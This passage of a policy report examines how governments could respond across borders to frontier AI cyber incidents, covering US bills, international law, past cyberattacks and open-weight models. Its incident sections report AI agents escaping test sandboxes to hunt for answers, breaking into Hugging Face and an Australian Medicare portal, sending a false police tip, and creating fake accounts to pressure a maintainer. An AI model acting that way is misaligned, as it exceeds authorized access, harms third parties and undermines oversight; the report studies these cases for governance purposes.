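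Congress was considering three main bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the closest of the three to bank supervision because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it would give foreign regulators an American counterpart but few American rules to compare with their own.

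An American regulator might still do little for other countries. It would need legal authority to share confidential findings with them, and it would answer to American politicians. In September, the White House asked that new models be kept from Britain's AISI, which fits Tarullo's warning about home regulators. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would face the same pressure.

California has part of a supervisory system. Under its Senate Bill 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to a state office. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. But the state office does not license models, and it cannot commit the federal government to anything. China's national internet regulator reviews many AI services before companies offer them to the public. Its reviews focus on content and services inside the country, so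 they give foreign governments little assurance about attacks abroad.

### Which rules could another country accept?

The CFTC's approach could save AI regulators from repeating one another's work, but foreign regulators could not yet apply it to federal oversight in the United States. The CFTC accepts foreign rules only if they bind the firm, and the testing framework in the June executive order is voluntary. A licensing law would meet that condition. The EU could then decide whether American evaluations were good enough to replace some of its own, while keeping its power to act against a developer that broke the rules.

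Countries without frontier developers could start sooner by relying on EU law. Kenya, for instance, could accept a developer's compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act in place of a separate Kenyan evaluation, and ask for the results of the evaluations that article requires. This would be cheaper for both sides, though the EU is not the developers' home supervisor and its AI Office has few people to check what they report. Kenya would also have to require the same safeguards for customers in Kenya, since developers can vary some safeguards by country.

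The 20 months that Goldman Sachs waited would be far too long for approving individual models, which developers replace every few months. Regulators could avoid such a wait for each model by assessing another country's law and testing methods once, then accepting that country's test results for new models until the law or the methods changed.

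## What do cross-border cyber incidents teach?

Financial regulators could usually set their conditions before a foreign firm did any harm. A government hit by a cyberattack from abroad starts with damaged systems and often doesn't know who attacked it, and much of the evidence is in a country where its police have no powers. Governments have nearly twenty years of experience with this problem, mostly from attacks by foreign military units and criminal gangs. In 2026 they also had to deal with AI developers whose agents had broken into other people's computers during tests.

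### When is a state responsible?

A state is responsible under international law for an act that is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes to another state. The UN's International Law Commission set out the tests for attribution in 2001, in articles that courts and governments treat largely as settled law. Acts by a state's own organs in their official role count as acts of the state, even if officials exceed their instructions. Acts by private people count only in a few situations, chiefly when the state instructs them, directs or controls the operation, or later adopts the act as its own. Control is hard to establish. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this did not make it responsible for their individual crimes. A government that only tests a company's models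 before release has far less control over the company's AI agents than the United States had over the contras.

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop others from causing harm. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never decided who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. It said that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call this due diligence.

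Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that it does. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule, and the United States has said it has not found the practice to support a general duty of due diligence. A foreign regulator with a complaint about a company in San Francisco would therefore be relying on a duty that the company's home government does not accept.

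Governments have agreed on a weaker version. In 2015 experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" by computer, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it. A 2021 UN report explained that a state warned in good faith of such an act should take reasonable steps to deal with it, but is not expected to monitor everything on its territory.

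If a state has broken an obligation, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty commitment. Countermeasures may target only the responsible state, and only to make it stop or repair the harm. They must be proportionate and must not involve force, and the injured state must normally demand a remedy first. These conditions do not apply to unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas or cancelling a contract.

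### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian tax software and reached companies around the world within hours. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck lost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

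Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, and several allies agreed. Russia denied the accusation. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018 and charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, but none of them has stood trial. In July 2020, 37 months after the attack, the EU froze the assets of the unit it held responsible, using its new law on cyber sanctions for the first time. That law treats a sanction on a person or unit as separate from a finding that a state is responsible, which made it easier for the EU's governments to agree.

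Nobody recovered the losses from Russia, though Merck got money from its insurers after an American court held in 2023 that a policy exclusion for warlike acts did not apply to the attack. Publicly blaming Russia put the facts on record and gave allies a basis for joint sanctions, but it did little for the companies that paid for the damage.

### REvil

The criminal group REvil rented its ransomware to other criminals. On 2 July 2021 one of them attacked customers of Kaseya, an American company whose software other firms use to manage computers remotely. The attack affected up to 1,500 businesses and forced the Swedish supermarket chain Coop to close most of its shops. A week later President Biden told President Putin that if the United States supplied enough information about who was responsible, it expected Russia to act against ransomware operations on its soil, even those the state did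 not sponsor.

Biden's demand closely followed the idea of due diligence, although his government did not accept it as a general legal duty. The demand worked for a while. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service announced that, at the United States' request, it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 people and seized cash and 20 luxury cars. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and by April a Russian official was saying that Washington had closed the channel between the two governments. Russian courts eventually convicted eight men, mainly over stolen payment cards and malicious software rather than the Kaseya attack. Four went free in 2025 because they had already served their time in detention.

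Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of the group, on an American warrant after he crossed into Poland in October 2021. In 2024 an American court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for his part in attacks that included the one on Kaseya. Poland had a standing extradition arrangement with the United States, while Russia's help depended on relations between the American and Russian presidents and ended when those relations collapsed.

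### Costa Rica's emergency

In April 2022 the Russian-speaking group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies. Conti demanded $10 million, later $20 million, and the government refused to pay. Tax and customs systems stayed offline until June. Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day, the first by any country over ransomware. On 31 May another group, Hive, attacked the public health service, which shut down its systems and lost tens of thousands of appointments.

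Spain gave Costa Rica protective software, and the United States, Israel and Microsoft gave technical help. The United States also offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders, and in March 2023 it announced $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's defences. None of them had to prove that a state was responsible, so help came much faster than the sanctions over NotPetya. But Costa Rica had no right to this help, and most of the money came almost a year after the attack.

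Police abroad also acted against Hive in ways that Costa Rica could not have. From July 2022 the FBI had secret access to Hive's network and gave victims the keys to unlock their files, though this came too late to save the appointments lost in June. In January 2023 the FBI and the German and Dutch police shut the group down.

### Getting evidence from another country

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main treaty on cybercrime. It has about eighty parties, including the United States, Australia, Britain and Costa Rica, but not Russia or China. Parties must make hacking a crime and help one another's investigations. If Australian police want records from a company in California, they can ask a 24-hour contact point to have the company preserve them. The records must stay intact for at least 60 days while the police prepare a formal request to see them. The records can be preserved within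 hours, but the police often wait months to obtain their contents.

The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the UN cybercrime convention, in December 2024. It uses similar procedures and extends them to electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Human rights groups object that governments could use it to pursue critics abroad. The convention opened for signature in October 2025, when China and Russia signed it and the United States did not. It takes effect after 40 ratifications. Dozens of countries, including the United States, Australia and Britain, already have treaties with China on legal assistance in criminal cases. If the UN convention takes effect and China ratifies it, police in other countries that ratify it could also use a treaty to request evidence held by Chinese developers. A state may still refuse a request that it thinks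 would harm its security.

Both treaties serve criminal investigations. A regulator that wants to know why an AI agent escaped but does not suspect a crime cannot use either.

### What happened in the AI incidents, and who knew when

The first incident involved deliberate attackers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign run through its coding agent. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the campaign targeted technology, finance, chemicals and government, and that people stepped in at only a few decision points. Anthropic says that over about ten days it closed the attackers' accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November.

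In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers with no human attacker involved. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their safety filters off, when they escaped the test environment and went looking for the test's answers. California later alleged in a lawsuit that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which also reports that they reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted.

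Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government portal in June. The portal publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

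| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff open the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
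| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed patients' records. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that OpenAI explained it had wanted to investigate and give Canberra a full account. They add that the breaches also affected a crime statistics office in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

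A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovery, the prime minister's office would have known after about 66 days instead of 92. Most of the remaining delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything, and only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened it. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days, and a staffed contact point for developers could largely prevent that kind of delay.

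Anthropic's models also acted on real systems. Smalley and Greig report that in July the company disclosed that its agents had compromised at least three organisations. It did not name them, so a regulator in Belgium could not tell from the announcement whether any of them was Belgian. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions on websites, some belonging to American government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Although the police were in Anthropic's own country, they received no prompt warning, and Fortune reported that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

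In Britain, the government body AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July with internet access enabled and cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten test runs and published an account the same month.

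AISI's incident is the easiest of these to attribute to a state because AISI is a British government body. If the maintainer lived in another country, that country could argue that Britain was responsible even though nobody at AISI intended the attack. The country would still have to show that Britain broke an obligation, which is hard when the attack did no damage.

### What could the affected authorities do?

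| Incident | Criminal inquiry | Data-breach law | Claim in court where the responsible party is based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude | Clear crime, but the suspects are probably in China | Binds the hacked organisations | Little prospect in China |
| Hugging Face | Hard to show that a person intended it | Binds Hugging Face | Hugging Face and its customers could sue OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | Same difficulty | Probably does not apply if the agent saw no personal data | Australia could sue, but most of its loss is staff time |
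| AISI's test | Same difficulty | Little sign that it applies | Possible in Britain, but with little damage to claim |
| Claude on real websites | Same difficulty, with little harm | Depends on what the agents saw | Little damage to claim |

**A criminal inquiry** suits the espionage campaign best. The hackers meant to break in, and Anthropic was a witness rather than a suspect. A country where a company was hacked could ask the United States for Anthropic's records under the Budapest Convention, although it would probably never arrest anyone.

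The accidents are much harder to prosecute. Australia's basic offence of accessing restricted data applies to harm inside Australia even if the person responsible is abroad, but that person must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. No OpenAI employee seems to have wanted the agent to enter the portal. A company can be guilty too, but under the Budapest Convention's model of corporate liability, a human being rather than an AI agent has to commit the offence for the company's benefit.

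Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that the models went rogue, because it shifts attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. A prosecutor could argue that a company whose agents had escaped before was reckless to keep testing in the same way. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) shows that this view has support in Australia. The argument would be easier to apply to offences that require only recklessness than to the basic offence of access.

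Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised in September that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*, 2026). On 10 November his government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. One was to look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, which makes a company guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. A version for AI agents would let a court judge OpenAI by how well it had contained its tests rather than by what anyone there intended. It would come too late for the Medicare breach, because criminal law seldom applies to past conduct, and Australia would still need American help to collect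 a fine from an American company without enough assets in Australia.

Data-breach law usually requires the organisation that held the data to report a breach. If the five datasets contained Europeans' personal data and the breach put those people at risk, Hugging Face would have 72 hours to tell a regulator under the EU's GDPR. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to report. A data-protection authority could argue that OpenAI became responsible for any personal data its agents copied to OpenAI's computers, but that argument would not apply to a breach like the one in Australia if the agent took only statistics and program files.

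A regulator needs a law to enforce a demand for notification, and few countries have one. Australia had none that covered this case. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review only asks officials to consider a notification duty and sets no start date, although Reuters headlined its 10 November report *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

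California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, but it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that a developer has to report an incident, within 15 days of discovering it, only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Schwab and colleagues found related gaps in many of the countries they studied. Developers there need not report near misses, and no procedure adds up small incidents that together reveal a serious problem, so regulators could miss a series of minor escapes from one company's tests.

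### The home state's courts, and California's suit

American states had more power over OpenAI than Australia did. A coalition of states wrote to the company about the Hugging Face break-in on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Three weeks later Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal order to produce information (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Australia has more than 27 million people and Alabama about five million, yet the Australian parliament had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to send someone. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, flew in for a hearing on 6 October, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not appear (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

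California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that the tests were secure. It states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The complaint also mentions attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", which makes the Canberra breach part of the California case.

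No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI had published since July (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other companies having the same problem is some evidence that it is difficult, but little evidence about whether OpenAI's tests were careful enough.

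The fines may be the smallest part of the case. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for such a company. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and wants the court to order changes to how the company works. An order to isolate its tests properly would protect portals in Australia as well as in California.

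Even with subpoenas, getting information has been slow. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

A foreign government could bring its own claim in an American court. The main federal hacking statute lets government bodies sue an intruder if their losses reach $5,000 in a year, but the intruder must have acted intentionally, and the statute rules out claims over negligently designed software. An ordinary negligence claim wouldn't require proof of intent, but the government would have to prove a loss, and the loss from the Medicare portal was probably small.

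Asking an American court for evidence may be more useful. A federal statute lets judges order a company to produce documents for a foreign proceeding, including a criminal investigation before any charges, and a foreign authority can apply directly. The judge may refuse or narrow the request. An Australian regulator could use this statute to seek OpenAI's test records if it were at least planning a proceeding of its own.

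### Why an accident fits these rules badly

Governments took months to publicly name the attacker behind NotPetya, whereas OpenAI itself disclosed that it was responsible for the Medicare breach. Much of the law and diplomacy of cyberspace is meant to identify, expose and punish attackers who hide. It is much less useful to a country that already knows who was responsible and wants to prevent the next accident.

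State responsibility hardly applies, because OpenAI is a private company and nobody suggests that the American government directed its agents. Even the voluntary UN norm covers "internationally wrongful acts", which a private company acting alone does not normally commit. Due diligence fits better because it concerns harm that a state fails to prevent, but it depends on what the state knew. In June the American government could hardly have stopped a breach that OpenAI had not noticed. After the Hugging Face break-in, it would find it harder to claim that it didn't know how such tests can go wrong, so Australia would have a stronger argument about a repeat in 2027. Unless the United States has breached an international obligation, Australia may not take countermeasures. It could still cancel its contracts with OpenAI, which needs no legal justification beyond the contracts themselves.

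Older law on physical accidents comes closer to what happened. From the 1920s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. But the fumes drifted for years with both governments' knowledge, whereas an AI agent can enter a system and leave it in an hour. The tribunal also had Canada's consent to decide the case.

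The Space Liability Convention of 1972 requires a state to pay for damage on the ground from any object launched from its territory, even if a private company launched it and no one was at fault. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Under a similar treaty for escaped AI agents, victims would not have to prove what anyone at the developer intended. The US government would also have to pay for the mistakes of companies it does not yet supervise, which would give it good reason either to stay out of the treaty or to start supervising them.

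## What if the capability is published openly, or the home government will not cooperate?

Lawsuits, treaties and supplier contracts depend on someone still controlling the model. A court can order OpenAI to isolate its tests, but it cannot recall a model file after people in many countries have copied it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI now publish the most capable open-weight models, so the United States is a foreign regulator for these models. It cannot license Moonshot or inspect its offices in Beijing.

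| What an authority wants | Closed model run by a foreign developer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| To test it | Needs the developer's agreement, or a public version | Needs only computers and skilled staff |
| To stop misuse | The developer can watch users and close accounts | Only a company that hosts the model can do so |
| To keep safeguards in place | The developer can update them | Users can remove them |
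| To withdraw it | The developer can switch it off | Nobody can recall the copies |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes if stored at half a byte each, a common compact format. A file that size fits on one portable drive and takes about 31 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. Running the model is much harder. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 specialised processors. A regulator can therefore probably do little to control who copies K3, but most people who want to use it have to rent either access to the model or the computers to run it.

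### Kimi K3 in British and American tests

Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, published joint test results on 23 July. K3 was already open to the public, so they did not have to negotiate for access, whereas ENISA had to for Mythos. CAISI was similarly quick in 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in the month of its release.

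The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One, ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far the model gets with each flaw, from crashing the program to running code of its own choice, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. The score counts partial progress, and K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20.

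The other test was the 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap. A low rate is little reassurance to defenders, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 88 per cent. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert staff, whereas the simulated network had no penalty for setting off alarms.

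The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks. For a criminal with an ordinary account, the difference between K3 and the American models was therefore smaller than the gap in their scores. Because of how K3 was hosted, the testers could also run only some of the tests, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone.

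The security company Irregular reached a similar result in its own tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long attacks but had no verified success on the hardest set. A regulator relying on general rankings would have formed a different impression. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that K3 came third among all model families on several broad benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

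### How long is the lag?

AISI measures how far an open model lags by finding the closed model it matches and counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

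How far open models lag behind the leading ones depends on the task. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Open models seem to take longer to learn to build working exploits. A bank should therefore expect attackers with open models to find its weaknesses well before those models can exploit the hardest ones unaided.

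Z.ai has since published the weights of GLM-5.3, in October, and on 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its weights due by 4 November. Moonshot had removed cyber-related material from the new model's training while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Its failure rate was therefore twice as high, but K3.1 Pro still did better than K3.

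Removing the material is a stronger safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because a user cannot simply reactivate a skill the model never learned. A well-funded group could still train the model further on its own hacking data. Moonshot also aimed only to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, so it could meet that goal and still release a model with any cyber capability that closed models already have.

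By September ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, one could match GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI measured the lag on easier tasks, but a supervisor would be unwise to plan on having much longer.

### Would Beijing stop a dangerous release?

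The Chinese government has far more power over Moonshot than any foreign authority does, but it has not decided how to use that power. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that President Xi Jinping's July speech called both for open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. The same month, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

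On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict exports of tools that discover vulnerabilities. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), it would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft also covers AI agents that serve national defence and core government work.

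The draft applies when a company transfers the technology or runs it on servers abroad, but not when foreigners use a Chinese model through a website or app. A foreign regulator worried about attackers might welcome that distinction, because a developer can monitor the users of its own service but not those who run the weights themselves. But the distinction would also leave other countries dependent on a service that Beijing could order closed.

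AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's AI export rules would simplify licensing for open releases and exempt technology already in the public domain. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) describes these licences as automatic. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that can also hack would count as a restricted hacking tool. If it did not, the ban on malicious software generators would do little about a successor to K3.

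Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and licensing abroad. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3's weights were also public by then. Beijing has not publicly blocked any open model for being too dangerous. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that the government is making clear that it can shut off the supply, but is not doing so.

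Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro is the best sign of restraint so far, but the draft rules are very unlikely to have caused it. Moonshot announced the finished model eight days after the ministries published the draft, and it had to choose the training data long before that. Concern about its reputation or private pressure from officials could explain the filtering, but foreign regulators cannot rely on either.

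### What Washington and others have done about Chinese models

K3's release revived a debate in Washington over restricting open models the way the United States already restricts advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to the consultancy Trivium China. Another proposal was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to buy American technology for its next model, but it would not remove the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

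By mid-October the government had taken neither step against Chinese open-model companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response: bans on government purchasing, support for American open models, and technical defences by American developers. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing conversation history to make it harder to extract the model's reasoning and train a competitor on it. If distillation helps open models catch up, such defences could keep them behind for longer without any new law.

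Bank supervisors have also used their ordinary powers. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-built technology and how they would shut down AI agents. Australia and Taiwan began with their own offices, barring DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, largely because they worried about security and about data reaching China. Those worries apply less when a ministry runs the published weights on its own isolated computers.

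Control over chips gives Washington leverage that most countries lack. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the November rule on remote access requires data centres abroad to identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. American chip controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese developers have found ways around them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one such chokepoint because developers need it before they have a model to publish.

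American law may also protect open publication. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any licensing system protect speech anyway. The encryption program PGP is a precedent. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released it for free in 1991, and it soon spread abroad, although export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case, and by then people around the world were using the program.

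Companies and defenders also have reasons to oppose restrictions. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the frontier. A bank can run such a model on its own computers, without sending confidential source code to an American company, and keep it as a fallback if the US government cuts off access to a closed one. The Decoder notes that open models are also much cheaper to run.

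These arguments are strong for models whose abilities attackers can already get elsewhere, because a restriction would mostly burden people who obey it. They are much weaker for the first open model that can break into a well-defended network, because attackers could start using it the day it was released, while defenders would need time to test their own systems with it and repair what they found.

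### Why a ban at home does not stop an attacker abroad

Suppose Belgium made it illegal to download or run K3. Belgian banks and universities would delete their copies, and Belgian cloud companies would stop offering it. A criminal in another country could still rent K3 there and attack a Belgian hospital over the internet. The attack was already illegal in Belgium, and a second offence is unlikely to deter someone willing to commit that crime. The hospital would also have lost a tool for checking its own software.

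A recent attack on South Korean banks also appears to have come from abroad. Constantin reports that the security company CrowdStrike believes a person in China probably used a Chinese-built AI agent together with Anthropic's Claude Code. A South Korean ban on the agent would have applied to the banks but not to an attacker in China.

The EU would have the same difficulty with a recall. The AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk, so the Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw a model that does from the EU. But even if Moonshot took down its own copy, others could remain on mirror sites and file-sharing networks. CEPS counts 13 jurisdictions that investigated DeepSeek after its January 2025 launch, and the weights remained available.

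A local ban can still serve other purposes, such as keeping government data away from a foreign company or stopping a power company from depending on an agent that nobody has tested properly.

### What remains when requests fail

Open publication makes **early testing** easier. For both K3 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot allowed up to 11 days between announcing the model and publishing its weights. In July, AISI and CAISI reported on K3 before the deadline for publishing its weights. A smaller country could share the testing with others, since the published file is the same everywhere. Testers should also remove the safeguards and train the model further on hacking tasks, because attackers can do both.

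**A warning** is most useful if it tells defenders what has changed. A hospital cannot act on "K3 is dangerous." The July results supported a more specific warning that anyone able to run K3 might now be able to break into a small, poorly defended network without expert help, but that K3 still could not produce complete browser exploits.

Regulators have to start preparing when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, because waiting for an open model with the same ability uses up the time they had to prepare. The ECB's July letter gave banks almost four months just to submit their action plans, which is roughly the shorter end of AISI's estimate of the lag between closed and open models. Supervisors could instead set a deadline for the most urgent repairs as soon as a closed model passes a new test, and let banks finish the longer plan afterwards.

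**Rules for local hosts** can restore some of the control that publication removes. A regulator could require any company that rents out K3 on its territory to check customers' identities, keep records and close accounts used for attacks. An attacker does not need to own a data centre, because renting 64 processors would cost $192 an hour at an assumed $3 per processor per hour. Sharing a host's copy of the model would be even cheaper. The same rules could cover ordinary cloud companies, though these companies may find it hard to tell what a customer is running. An attacker can move to a country without such rules, but the more countries adopt them, the fewer options the attacker has.

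CEPS also proposes duties for platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. A platform could hold back a very large new model for two weeks while a public institute tested it. It could also remove copies altered for attacks. These measures would slow casual users more than determined ones, who could get the model elsewhere.

Firms that use open models need rules of their own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes that K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. A supervisor could require any bank that lets K3 act on its systems to set such limits and enforce them with restricted permissions as well as written instructions. The supervisor would not need an agreement with Moonshot or Beijing, because the bank runs the model itself.

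## What can diplomacy obtain, and what leverage stands behind it?

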